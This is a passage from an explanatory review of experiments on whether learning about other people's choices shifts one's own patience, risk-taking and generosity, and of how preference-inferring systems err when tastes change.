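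Practice could have produced the same result, because every participant learned about a majority and nobody simply answered the questions twice. Consistency is also a flawed measure of certainty, because people's answers become more consistent when their tastes move away from the point where they are undecided, even if they are no surer of what they want. One group, choosing how many pandas to save, gambled about 16% of the time before learning that the majority was cautious and 6% afterwards, so their later answers would rarely contradict each other.

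Before meeting the impatient partner, Anna would give the same answer to the £80 question twice in a row about 51% of the time. Afterwards she would do so about 75% of the time. If her K had risen to 0.023 but her uncertainty had stayed at 1.2, the figure would still have been 68%. So about 17 points of the gain in consistency come from the change in her taste, and the other seven come from her being surer of it.

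A fair test therefore has to estimate the width of a person's taste distribution separately from its centre. It also has to compare people who learned about a partner with people who only repeated the choices. Panizza and colleagues designed their experiment to do both, using choices about how much to help or harm a stranger.

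## Is uncertainty about one's own tastes the right explanation?

People could move toward a partner's choices without learning anything about themselves. They might copy the partner automatically, much as people pick up an accent. Or they might change because they guess that the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. The design of these experiments encourages that guess. Anna answers questions about money, learns about a very patient person and then answers the same kind of question again, so she may well suspect that the experimenter hopes to see a difference.

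Anna can also learn about a social norm from a partner's choices. She may learn that patience is the respectable choice, or she may already know that and learn that other people follow the norm. Either way, she would wait more often because it seems proper, even though she minds waiting as much as before.

She may also simply like agreeing with people. Chung, Christopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Social signals of safety and risk confer utility and have asymmetric effects*, had people choose between gambles alone and then after seeing what others had picked. They argue that another person's choice makes an option more valuable to the observer. *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* expresses this idea as a bonus, ψ, for choosing what a peer chose:

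U = p × V^ρ + ψ

The rest is the formula Pan and colleagues used to value gambles, where V is the prize and ρ is the person's taste for risk. A peer's choice does not change that part.

The same bonus could look like a change in patience. Suppose Anna's K stays at 0.01 and agreeing with a partner who would wait gives her satisfaction worth £5. The £100 in 30 days is worth £77 to her, and the bonus brings it to £82, so she turns down £80 today. An observer who didn't know about the bonus would conclude that her K had fallen below 0.0083. The observer could discover the mistake by offering larger sums. If the choice were between £800 today and £1,000 in 30 days, the delayed money would be worth £769 to her, and the extra £5 would not be enough to make her wait. If her K had really fallen to 0.005, she would wait in both cases.

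### Paying to help or harm a stranger

Panizza and colleagues tested most of these explanations against each other. Their 369 participants, with an average age of 22, repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. One option always gave them 100 points and the stranger 50. The other usually gave them fewer points and left the stranger either better or worse off. Each point was worth €0.10, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision from each pair of participants.

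They described a person's attitude to the stranger as an angle, α:

V = points for oneself + tan(α) × points for the stranger

When α is 0°, a person gives the stranger's points no weight, and at 45° they weigh them as much as their own. At −45° they would give up a point to take one away from the stranger. Suppose the alternative gives both people 85 points, so the participant loses 15 and the stranger gains 35. The participant should accept if tan(α) is more than 15/35, which means an α above 23°. Three quarters of the participants were generous on balance, with an average α of 20°, so a typical generous participant would narrowly turn this offer down. The others averaged −22°.

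Halfway through, about two thirds of the participants predicted 63 choices made by an agent much more extreme than most of them. Generous participants predicted an agent with an α of about 45°, and spiteful ones an agent with an α of about −45°. Depending on the condition, the agent was one previous participant, the majority of a group of previous participants, or a computer that followed a fixed criterion. The computer made the same choices as the group, so any difference in how participants reacted to the two must have been due to who or what they thought was choosing. The remaining participants did the task twice without predicting anyone's choices.

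Extreme agents also made the results easier to interpret, because two other possible causes of change would usually move participants away from them. Noise would tend to bring participants' second scores back toward the average, and earlier research suggested that people become more selfish as such games go on.

| Whose choices participants predicted | Movement toward the agent | Movement without the "compliant" participants |
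|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | −1° (−2 to 0) | 0° (−1 to 1) |
| A computer's | 4° (2 to 6) | 3° (0 to 5) |
| One person's | 6° (3 to 8) | 5° (2 to 7) |
| A group's | 5° (4 to 7) | 5° (3 to 7) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. For participants who predicted nobody's choices, the researchers calculated the movement as if there had been an extreme agent. A shift of 5° would take the typical generous participant from 20° to 25°, enough to accept the offer of 85 points each.

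### Were participants trying to please the experimenter?

A computer has no tastes and follows no norms, so Panizza and colleagues reasoned that only automatic imitation or a demand effect could explain the shift toward it. To distinguish the two, they looked for participants who seemed eager to please. Someone who thinks the experimenter wants to see every kind of behaviour may pay to help the stranger on some trials and to harm them on others, which is otherwise an odd way to spend money. The researchers classed participants as compliant if they had chosen both the helpful and the harmful alternatives at least a quarter of the time before predicting anyone's choices. About 17% met this criterion.

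Without the people above a cutoff for compliance, the shift toward the computer was no longer clearly different from the result for people who had predicted nobody (p = 0.058). That is weak evidence on its own, since the shift only fell from 4° to 3° and was still significantly above zero. A second analysis gave clearer results by using each person's degree of compliance instead of a cutoff. It implied that a person with no sign of compliance would move only 0.2° toward a computer, but 3.7° toward a person and 4.7° toward a group. The researchers concluded that a demand effect explained most of the shift toward the computer, but not the shifts toward people.

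Their measure of compliance may not capture compliance alone, because people who are unsure how they feel about a stranger, or who answer carelessly, will also help on some trials and harm on others. But this gives the Bayesian account little support. If the measure reflected uncertainty about one's own attitude, high scorers should have moved further toward human agents, and they did not do so significantly.

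### Did participants become surer of themselves?

If people learn their own tastes from others, their choices should become more consistent. Panizza and colleagues found that participants' choices did so in all four conditions, including the one where participants made no predictions about other people, so practice is the obvious explanation.

The gain in consistency hardly differed between conditions, although people who had predicted a group gained more than people who had predicted nobody (p = 0.026). In four of the other five comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference by a factor of about 3 to 6. The researchers took this similarity as evidence against preference learning.

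This result is evidence against a large gain in certainty, but the Bayesian model predicts only a small one here. If a person gives the agent's choices a weight of w, the model predicts that their uncertainty will fall from u to u × √(1 − w). Participants moved roughly 5° of the 25° that typically separated them from the agent, which makes w about 0.2. Their uncertainty should then have fallen by about 11%, beyond any reduction from practice. With 66 people predicting one person's choices and 74 predicting a computer's, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference that small. The one clear difference between conditions also fits the model, because a majority's choices should be better evidence about what people like than one person's.

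### What participants thought was appropriate

The remaining explanation was social norms. At the end of the experiment, participants who had predicted an agent's choices rated how socially appropriate it would be to choose various alternatives. They earned €3 if a randomly selected rating matched the majority's, so they had a reason to report what they thought other people believed. Among those who had predicted the computer's choices, generous participants said that giving was appropriate and taking was not, while spiteful participants said the opposite.

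Participants who had predicted people's choices gave much the same ratings as those who had predicted a computer's, so they don't seem to have learned a new norm from the people. Panizza and colleagues therefore suggest that participants already believed in a norm and learned how closely others follow it. They reached this explanation by elimination and could not measure it directly. It therefore depends on whether they considered every plausible alternative and ruled each one out, and the evidence against preference learning is inconclusive.

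The ratings are also weak evidence that norms guided people's choices. Participants gave them after making all their decisions, so they may have been justifying what they had done. False-consensus bias could explain why generous and spiteful people each expected the majority to share their view.

### Does the result extend to patience?

Panizza and colleagues don't claim that their conclusions apply to risk or patience, and there is good reason not to assume they do. Generosity depends heavily on who is watching. In experiments that Panizza and colleagues cite, people gave far less once even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. When Anna decides whether to wait for £100, nobody else gains or loses, so other people have less reason to approve or disapprove. Norms may still have some influence, since many people admire patience and look down on impulsiveness.

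A demand effect is harder to dismiss, because participants can try to please an experimenter in any task. In the control experiments by Garvert and colleagues, people shifted toward a computer's preferences but did not shift after the sorting task. A demand effect could produce that pattern too, because the sorting task didn't present anybody's preferences, so participants had no reason to think they were supposed to adopt any. Pleasing the experimenter also costs participants little money. If Anna waits for the £100 when she would rather have the £80, she loses about £3 by her own reckoning, and only if the experimenter happens to pick that question for payment.

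There is some direct evidence that influence can change choices without changing tastes. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) studied 32 people who could earn an extra €2 to €8 by lying about a die roll. Participants lied on 55% of trials at first, and on 70% while they were also learning to predict the reports of a dishonest group. With an honest group, they lied on 60%, which was not significantly different from the initial rate.

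The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. In one, the weights people gave to money and to the moral cost of lying moved toward the group's. In the other, these weights stayed the same, but lying became more attractive the more people expected the group to lie. The second fitted best, with an estimated 90% probability that it described more people than any of the three other models tested.

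This supports something like Chung and colleagues' bonus for agreement, at least for lying. But Benistant and colleagues fitted these models to only 28 people, who alternated between predicting the group's choices and making their own. An agreement bonus seems most likely to matter when people have just been thinking about the others. Thomas and colleagues found shifts in patience even when participants made their own choices in a separate block. That is a little harder to explain with an agreement bonus, though people can remember a partner and still want to agree with them.

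People's choices also depend on who is watching. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* describes an experiment in which participants learned partners' tastes for risk and then gambled while a partner watched. They tended to adjust their choices toward what they thought that partner would prefer. If they had only been learning about their own tastes, it shouldn't have mattered who was watching. The researchers think the most likely explanation is a wish to fit in, although some participants may have believed that the partner knew something useful about the gambles.

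### Influence during adolescence

The best evidence for the uncertainty account comes from young people. Uncertainty and the shift both fell in the 569 people whom Reiter and colleagues tested twice. At the first test, older participants in the full sample of 784 were also less uncertain and shifted less than younger ones. The decline on the second test could just mean that people had got used to the task. But practice should have had most of its effect early on, and the 55 people who also took a test after six months had changed significantly after eighteen months but not after six.

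The age effects were small. Age correlated with the shift at −0.10, so it accounted for about 1% of the differences between people. Its correlation with uncertainty was −0.15. Using a mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that about 72% of the link between age and the shift could run through uncertainty.

That figure follows almost automatically from the other correlations. Uncertainty correlated with the shift at a little over 0.5, and −0.15 × 0.5 is −0.075, which is three quarters of the total effect of −0.10. The model estimates a person's uncertainty partly from how far they shift, which by itself produces some of the 0.5 correlation and therefore some of the mediation. Younger participants' choices also fitted the model less well, so some of what looks like uncertainty about patience may be inattention or a different way of making the choice.

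Reiter and colleagues also found that under-18s who shifted more at the first test reported larger improvements in their friendships by the second. The researchers see this as a sign that being open to influence can be healthy. The finding may also be explained by some teenagers caring more than others about getting along with people. Those teenagers might move toward a partner for social reasons, without being especially unsure how patient they are.

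### What happens when researchers create uncertainty?

If uncertainty causes influence, making people more uncertain should make them easier to influence. In *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, Ciranka and van den Bos asked 166 people aged 10 to 26 to choose between two jars of marbles. One jar always paid 5 points. The other paid 8, 20 or 50 points if the participant drew a blue marble and nothing otherwise. On half the trials participants could see all the marbles, and on the others they saw only brief samples and had to guess the odds. In the second half of the experiment they also saw which jar somebody else had chosen.

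When the other person chose the risky jar, participants took more risks, and knowing the odds made no detectable difference. When the other person chose the safe jar, participants became more cautious only if they had to guess the odds. The choices themselves therefore support the uncertainty explanation for cautious examples but not for risky ones.

The researchers also fitted a model in which a person acts as if their estimate of the odds came from seeing κ marbles. A peer who picks the risky jar has the same effect as ψ extra blue ones:

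new estimate = (p × κ + ψ) / (κ + ψ)

Suppose a participant estimates that a jar has a 50% chance of winning and treats a peer's choice as one more winning marble. The estimate rises to 67% if it was based on two marbles, but only to 52% if it was based on twenty. By this measure, people were more influenced when they had to guess the odds, and influence fell steadily with age instead of peaking in adolescence, as the researchers had predicted it would. Older participants were less uncertain when they had to guess the odds, and they also gave less weight to other people's choices regardless of uncertainty.

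This model has the same weakness as the one for patience, but it is more severe. When there is no peer, ψ is 0 and κ cancels out of the formula, so a person's solo choices contain no information about κ. The researchers could therefore estimate people's uncertainty only from how far a peer moved them. Doubling both κ and ψ would also leave every estimate unchanged. To separate uncertainty from sensitivity to others, the researchers had to assume that a person gives a peer's choice the same weight whether or not the odds are visible.

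Using this experiment to explain changes in taste has a more basic problem. Hiding the marbles affects people's beliefs about the odds, as masking the gambles did in Pan and colleagues' study, but nothing in the design made people less sure how much they liked risk.

Uncertainty can also make people more likely to follow a norm. *The role of emotion regulation in normative influence under uncertainty* describes an experiment with 837 people, some of whom were told what most others had chosen. Of those who were told, 58% made the popular choice, compared with 48% of those who weren't. The difference was clear among participants whom the researchers had made to feel uncertain, but small and not statistically significant among the rest. We would therefore expect a link between uncertainty and influence whether people were learning their own tastes or falling back on what everyone else does.

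### People with brain damage

If uncertainty alone made people easy to influence, the most uncertain people should shift the most. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (2025), by Su, Garvert and colleagues, reports a different pattern. The researchers gave the money-now-or-later task to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 healthy people. Most participants learned about one partner who was more patient than they were and one who was more impatient.

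People with prefrontal damage were about as certain of their own discount rates as healthy people, while those with damage elsewhere were clearly the least certain. Yet the prefrontal group was more influenced overall than the group with damage elsewhere (p = 0.026), and more influenced by impatient partners than the healthy group (p = 0.007). Patient partners influenced the prefrontal and healthy groups by similar amounts.

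The way the researchers measured influence weakens the comparison between the two groups with brain damage. Like Thomas and colleagues, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to score how far the distribution of a person's possible discount rates had moved. If the distribution moves without changing width, the score is proportional to (shift / width)². A person whose distribution is twice as wide therefore gets a quarter of the score for the same shift. This lowers the scores of uncertain people, so the group with damage elsewhere might have moved further than its scores suggest.

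The comparison with healthy people is more convincing because the prefrontal group was about equally uncertain. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for each person's uncertainty. They also had to adjust for impatience, because the prefrontal group's typical K was about twenty times higher at the start. No adjustment for a gap that large can be perfect, but something other than uncertainty seems to have made the prefrontal group easier to influence.

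The Bayesian model allows for another cause, because the weight people give a partner also depends on how relevant they think the partner is. Perhaps people with prefrontal damage expected impatient partners to be more like them. But when asked directly, they didn't report feeling more similar to impatient partners than to patient ones, and people who felt more similar to a partner weren't significantly more influenced.

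The researchers traced the effect to damage in the upper part of the region, which they suggest helps people keep their own preferences separate from other people's. If so, someone with damage there might absorb a partner's impatience without treating it as evidence, which is closer to automatic imitation than to inference. Earlier brain imaging had linked activity in this area to conformity, so damage might instead have been expected to make people less open to influence.

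*Social conformity is a heuristic when individual risky decision-making is disrupted* reports that people with damage to the insula or the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, two regions involved in weighing risks, also conformed more. These people had trouble valuing gambles in the usual way, and the researchers think they followed others as a simple fallback. This fits the idea that people rely on others when they can't tell what they want. But people can use that fallback without considering how similar the others are to them, and similarity is central to the Bayesian account.

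### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary people's uncertainty and the partner's relevance independently, and would hide some participants' choices from the experimenter. Everyone would learn about a partner who made the same kinds of choices. The Bayesian model then predicts how far each group will move and how much surer its members will become. The table uses the formula for the partner's weight and assumes that participants learn the partner's taste perfectly.

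| Uncertainty about own taste | Relevance of partner | Share of the distance moved | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.2) | High (dispersion 0.5) | 74% | 49% |
| Low (0.6) | High (dispersion 0.5) | 42% | 24% |
| High (1.2) | Lower (dispersion 1.13) | 36% | 20% |
| Low (0.6) | Lower (dispersion 1.13) | 12% | 6% |

If people imitate automatically, all four groups should move by similar amounts, because they all see the same kind of partner. If they enjoy agreeing, the effect should fade as the sums of money grow. A demand effect should shrink or disappear when the experimenter can't see what people choose.

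An experimenter can hide individual choices and still collect useful data. A program could arrange each participant's payment through a third party according to their real choice, then flip a random quarter of the answers before saving them. Nobody could tell from the saved data what a particular person had chosen, but the experimenter could still work out the group's average. If 60% of the saved answers were "wait", 70% of participants would have chosen to wait, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%.

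Norm-following is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because people may follow a norm even in private, and may follow it more closely when they are unsure. The experiment could tell some participants that their partner's answers to earlier questions about likes and dislikes closely matched their own. This would make the partner more relevant without giving the partner any authority over what is proper. If participants moved further toward such a partner and also became surer of their own choices, that would be hard to explain without some form of preference learning.

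Researchers would also need to change how sure people are of a taste without changing what they believe about the options. This is fairly easy with an unfamiliar drink, because half the participants can try it first. It is harder with patience, because people who spent several weeks waiting for real payments would learn whether the experimenter pays on time as well as how much they mind the wait.

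## Do the shifts last, and do they occur outside the laboratory?

Suppose Anna becomes less patient after an afternoon with an impatient partner. If she is back to normal a week later, her taste is stable and the afternoon disturbed it only briefly, but if she is still less patient a year later, her taste has changed.

In the worked example, the partner raised her K from 0.010 to 0.023, so that £100 in 30 days was worth £59 to her instead of £77. Suppose half of that shift, measured on the log scale, wears off every three days. After a week her K would be about 0.012 and the £100 would be worth about £74. An observer who tested her on the day would badly underestimate her usual patience, but waiting a week would remove most of the error.

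How long a shift lasts is also some evidence of its cause. If Anna likes agreeing with a partner, the shift should fade once she stops thinking about that partner. If she was trying to please the experimenter, it might vanish at home and come back whenever she returns to the laboratory. If she learned something about her own taste, the shift should last longer, because what she learned still applies after the experiment.

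She could still drift back by learning about more people. The model of Moutoussis and colleagues extends to several partners. Her taste then moves toward the average taste of the n people she has learned about, and the variance of that average as a guide to her own taste is σr² × (1 + 1/n), which is 2σr² when n is 1. Suppose that after the impatient partner she gets to know three people whose K is 0.010, as hers was at the start. The average of the four gets a weight of 0.47, and her K ends up at about 0.013. She would have lost two thirds of the shift without forgetting anything, so a fading shift is compatible with the idea that people learn their tastes from others.

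Garvert and colleagues measured people's discount rates soon after they had learned about a partner, and most later experiments on patience and risk also tested people soon afterwards. Reiter and colleagues retested hundreds of young people after about eighteen months, but they compared how far people shifted on each occasion rather than testing whether the first shift lasted. Their data might allow that test too. If the first shift lasted, people who had first met a patient partner should have started the second session more patient than similar people who had first met an impatient one.

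### Faces after a week, goods after several months

Experiments on faces and consumer goods give more direct evidence of how long the shifts last. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*, asked Chinese students to rate the attractiveness of 280 photographed women on an 8-point scale. After each rating, the students saw what they believed was the average rating from 200 other students. It matched their own rating a quarter of the time and otherwise fell one, two or three points above or below it. The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months.

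Participants' new ratings had moved toward the group's after one and three days, but the researchers found no sign of conformity after seven days or three months.

Noise can look like influence here, as it can with discount rates. A student who happens to give a face an 8 will probably rate it lower next time. Because the scale stops at 8, any group rating that differed was also lower, so the student appears to move toward the group. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* describes a way to measure this effect. The researchers told 13 students that a group rating existed for each face but never showed it to them, so any apparent movement toward that rating must come from noise. In experiments with a proper control group, this noise inflates the apparent conformity but doesn't account for all of it.

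According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Huang and colleagues controlled for noise in the first rating. Such noise would also affect the comparison as much after three months as after one day, so it can't explain why their effect appeared early and then disappeared. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* also reports conformity in ratings of faces a day later, after correcting for the same problem. But the children gave their ratings aloud to an experimenter, so some may have been trying to give the right answer.

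Izuma and Adolphs (2013, *Social Manipulation of Preference in the Human Brain*) reached a very different conclusion about how long the shifts last. They told participants which goods were liked by groups that the participants strongly liked or disliked. Participants' preferences moved toward those of the liked group and away from those of the disliked group. Psychologists call this effect cognitive balance. People are comfortable agreeing with those they like and disagreeing with those they don't.

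Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the region that Garvert and colleagues studied, rose with the gap between a participant's actual preference and the one that would have been in balance. It was also associated with later changes in preference, even several months afterwards. Izuma and Adolphs conclude that a single social encounter can change preferences for a long time.

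The researchers report a link between the earlier brain activity and the change measured several months later. This is good evidence that something lasted, but it doesn't show what fraction of the original shift remained. Noise is also a bigger worry over months than over days, because real influence may fade while noise won't. The results for the disliked group help address this worry. If the researchers presented both groups' opinions in the same way, noise should have moved people in the same direction relative to each group, but they moved in opposite directions.

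No weight between 0 and 1 makes the averaging rule predict movement away from a disliked group. The simpler version of the Bayesian account, in which people are either patient or impatient, can explain it. If Anna thought there was only a 20% chance that she and Ben were alike, learning that he is impatient would lower her estimate of the chance that she is impatient from 50% to 20%. But Izuma and Adolphs suggest that being out of balance may be unpleasant, since a follow-up study found that the same part of the brain also responded to bad monetary outcomes. If so, people changed their preferences to get rid of the discomfort, whether or not they had learned anything about themselves. The overlap is only weak evidence for this, because one brain region can respond to two things for different reasons.

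### Why might one shift last and another fade?

The two experiments differ too much to really contradict each other. Huang and colleagues gave students the opinions of about 200 anonymous strangers, while Izuma and Adolphs used groups that people had strong feelings about. Those feelings presumably lasted, so seeing the same goods months later could have brought back the same wish to agree or disagree. It would also be hard to remember what strangers thought of 280 similar faces. If the influence depends on remembering the group's opinion, it should fade about as fast as people forget that opinion.

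A rating of attractiveness may not measure taste alone either. Students could have taken the group's rating as a guide to what counts as a 5 or a 6, then returned to their own use of the scale a few days later.

The finding that conformity lasts three days is also imprecise. An effect that is significant after three days but not after seven may be fading gradually, with the later test too weak to detect what remains. A proper comparison of the two results would need to use the same goods and faces with both kinds of group and retest people at the same intervals.

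*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai and colleagues, 2016) tested nine ways of reducing people's automatic racial preferences on 6,321 people. All nine, including one sham, worked immediately, but none still worked after a delay of several hours to several days. Automatic racial preferences are very different from patience about money. But the researchers were trying to change these preferences and used large samples, and an immediate test alone would have made all nine methods look successful.

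### Do friends influence each other, or choose each other?

Outside the laboratory, friends often make similar choices, but this doesn't by itself show that they influence each other, because people also choose friends who are like them. Suppose half the population is patient and half is impatient, and people pick a friend of their own type 80% of the time. Then 80% of friendships will be between people of the same type even if nobody has influenced anybody.

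Following friends over time doesn't by itself show that they influence each other. Imagine 100 pairs of friends, of whom 60 match and 40 don't. If half of the mismatched pairs fall out, 80 pairs remain and 75% of them match, up from 60%. The friends seem to have grown more alike, though no one's preferences have changed. Friends also live through the same events, which can change their preferences in the same way. If a local factory closes, a whole circle of friends may start taking money now instead of waiting for it, even if none of them influenced the others.

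A researcher can avoid these problems by randomly varying what people know about their friends' choices. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, did this with a Brazilian brokerage and 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. In early 2012, brokers phoned one member of each pair and offered a risky one-year investment. The minimum investment was over $1,000, about half the typical client's monthly income.

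Anyone who chose to buy then entered a lottery with a 50% chance of getting the investment, so that wanting it could be separated from owning it. The broker phoned the other member of the pair on the same day, and only six of the 150 had already talked to their friend about the offer. If the friend had chosen to buy, what the broker told them was chosen at random.

| What the second client heard | Clients who chose to buy |
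|---|---|
| Nothing about the friend | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| The friend wanted it but lost the lottery | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| The friend wanted it and got it | 26 of 28 (93%) |

The difference between the top two rows is the effect of learning that a friend wanted the investment. The difference between the bottom two is the further effect of knowing that the friend would own it. The overall rise from 42% to 93% is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the evidence for each separate step is weaker (p = 0.043 and p = 0.044). If one person in the middle group had decided differently, one of the two steps would have missed the usual 5% threshold.

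This is a much tougher test than choosing between £80 and £100, because these clients were committing a large part of a month's income. The broker was trying to sell them the investment in all three conditions, so a wish to please the broker would not by itself explain the differences between conditions.

Bursztyn and colleagues could also check how much friends resembled each other before any influence. Some second clients had a friend who turned the investment down, and the brokers told them nothing about it. About 39% of these 72 people chose to buy, compared with 42% of the uninformed people whose friend had said yes. So friends' choices were hardly related unless one heard about the other's. But with groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 26 points, so the study doesn't show that similarity between friends is unimportant. An observer who only counted matching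 choices still couldn't have told whether they came from similarity or influence.

### Learning about the investment and wanting to match

The clients seem to have learned mostly about the investment. In a survey eight to ten months later, 67% of those who had heard about their friend's choice said it had improved their opinion of the investment's quality. Among people who rated their own financial knowledge as low, hearing that a friend wanted the investment raised the rate of buying from 33% to 92%, while people who rated their knowledge as high showed no such increase. The groups were tiny, but the difference between them was just significant (p = 0.047).

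A bonus for agreeing, like the one Chung and colleagues propose, could also have raised purchases in the middle group, since those clients knew what their friend had chosen. It doesn't explain very well why only the less knowledgeable clients responded. The Bayesian account of tastes explains this a little better, because someone new to investing may be unsure how much risk they like. But in the survey, 92% of the less knowledgeable clients in the middle group said their opinion of the investment had improved, compared with 11% of the more knowledgeable. That looks like a change of belief, as when Moutoussis's orange-lover hears that oranges don't sell.

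The effect of the friend's ownership is different, because the clients in the middle row had also heard that their friend wanted the investment. Among those who bought after hearing that their friend would own it, 60% said that earning the same return as the friend was a significant factor, and 44% said the same of being able to talk about it together. They may not have remembered their reasons well after so many months, and the survey asked about these particular motives instead of letting them give their own. They may also have taken the friend's successful purchase as a stronger recommendation. Of these buyers, 74% reported a higher opinion of the investment, compared with 57% in the middle group, although that difference could easily be chance.

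Neither effect requires a change in how much anyone minds risk or delay. A client could buy a risky one-year investment because it now seemed better, or because owning it with a friend was more fun, and still feel the same about waiting for £100. So although the experiment is strong evidence that friends influence real decisions, it is weak evidence that they change each other's tastes.

The clients were also unusually close to each other. Bursztyn and colleagues note that earlier studies of co-workers found smaller effects on investment decisions. This difference would fit the idea that people give more weight to those who resemble them, but friends also trust each other more and have more reason to care what the other owns.

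Each client made only one decision, so the experiment can't show how long the influence lasted. The investment had a fixed one-year term and couldn't be resold, so a client who bought it because of what a friend had done, then lost interest a few days later, would still have owned it for the full year.

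## What goes wrong when a learner assumes that preferences are fixed?

Suppose a savings app infers Anna's discount rate, K, from her choices, half made before she met the impatient partner and half after. In the Bayesian example, that meeting raised her K from 0.010 to 0.023. The app fits a single K to all the choices, so its estimate will be about 0.015, roughly the midpoint on the log scale, which was not her discount rate either before or after the meeting.

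Anna's case only illustrates the kind of mistake to expect. At a K of 0.015, £100 in 30 days is worth about £69, so the app predicts that she will turn down £65 today. That prediction would have been correct before the shift, when the delayed money was worth £77 to her, but it is wrong now that the money is worth £59.

The change also looks like random error. Suppose the app offered Anna £55, £65, £75 and £85 equally often in each period, always against £100 in 30 days, and she chose very consistently throughout, with a softmax temperature (T) of 1. If the app fits one K and one T to all of these choices, it again estimates that the delayed £100 is worth about £69 to her, but it estimates T at about 5.5, which makes her look erratic. It predicts a 68% chance that she will turn down the £65, but the true figure is now below 1%.

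More data of the same kind would only increase the app's confidence in the wrong answer. The dates would reveal the mistake, because Anna nearly always turned down £65 in the first period and nearly always took it in the second, whereas random errors would be spread across both periods.

Real choices are less consistent. If Anna is as unsure of her taste as people are in the Bayesian model, she would turn down the £65 about 69% of the time before the shift and 40% of the time after it. The app would then need about 43 answers to that question from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and it would have to divide the data at the point where the shift occurred.

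### Inconsistent or unsure?

Anna's answers might vary because she makes errors or because she is unsure of her taste. Which explanation is right hardly matters for measuring her typical K today. When Moutoussis and colleagues fitted a model of each explanation to data from their 738 participants, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99.

If Anna just makes errors, she learns nothing from a partner's choices. If she is unsure of her taste, they should influence her, so an estimate of her K may soon be out of date. The app could look for signs of uncertainty by varying the stakes, as errors should matter less when more money is involved. But even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that she is sure. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that someone unsure of their taste could settle on a best guess and act on it every time.

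Response times might help. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) shows how to estimate preferences from both what people choose and how long they take to choose it. In the drift diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they take longer to choose between options they value similarly. If Anna's answers vary and are slow, the two options are probably worth about the same to her.

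Inconsistent scores can be mistaken for changing preferences. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people who score a machine's behaviour while it learns raise their standards during the session, rewarding it for trying at first and later only for succeeding. The study found that similar behaviour often got different scores in tasks that needed longer planning and more exploration. That fits the hypothesis, but careless scoring would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to check whether scores for the same behaviour fell during the session.

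People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches such a person, for example someone trying different kinds of film. They prove that what the observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on how the person learns.

In one version, the observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that it is the one the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. If someone settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, the observer can't tell whether they quite like comedies or hate them.

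In the other version, the person follows the softmax rule, and their estimates of their own preferences converge on the truth. The observer can recover the true values by averaging over all the choices, because the early mistakes eventually make up a tiny share of the data. If Anna's K of 0.010 was a mistake about herself and 0.023 is the truth, pooling her choices would eventually recover 0.023. However, both results assume that the true values are fixed. If her taste keeps changing, the average may never match her current taste.

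### A lasting change or a passing influence?

If the app detects that Anna's choices have changed, it still can't determine from that afternoon's choices whether the change will last. If the change lasts, she will take the £65 next week. If it fades as quickly as in the earlier example, the delayed £100 will be worth about £74 to her by then, and she will refuse the £65.

In the second case, the app that pooled all her choices would predict correctly, and an app that relied only on her latest choices would not. So a learner that adapts quickly isn't always better than one that doesn't adapt at all.

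Observers need to limit how preferences can change, because a reward function that can change at every step will fit any behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. That rule would describe Anna's afternoon with one switch and her return to normal with another, but it couldn't predict the second switch from the first.

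Another approach is to assume stability only for a limited time. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (2026) estimates patience from repeated decisions, such as whether to repair a machine or keep running it. The payoffs must stay the same during the observed period, but they can change afterwards. A shorter period makes this assumption safer but leaves less data.

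Anna's own choices may change her preferences too. If she takes the money now several times in a row, she may have been impatient all along, or she may be getting used to not waiting. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) presents a theory in which past choices both reveal preferences and alter them. It shows that researchers can use choice data to separate the two effects if people behave as the model assumes.

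### What people want and how they choose

Alternatively, Anna's K may still be 0.010, and predicting her partner may have left her with a habit of choosing as the partner would. To find out what she wants, an observer has to separate her preferences from the way she turns them into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that looking for the simplest explanation won't separate the two.

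They describe a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Even then, every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. Acting on a guess is therefore dangerous. Whatever policy a machine follows, the person might have a reward function under which the machine's shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible.

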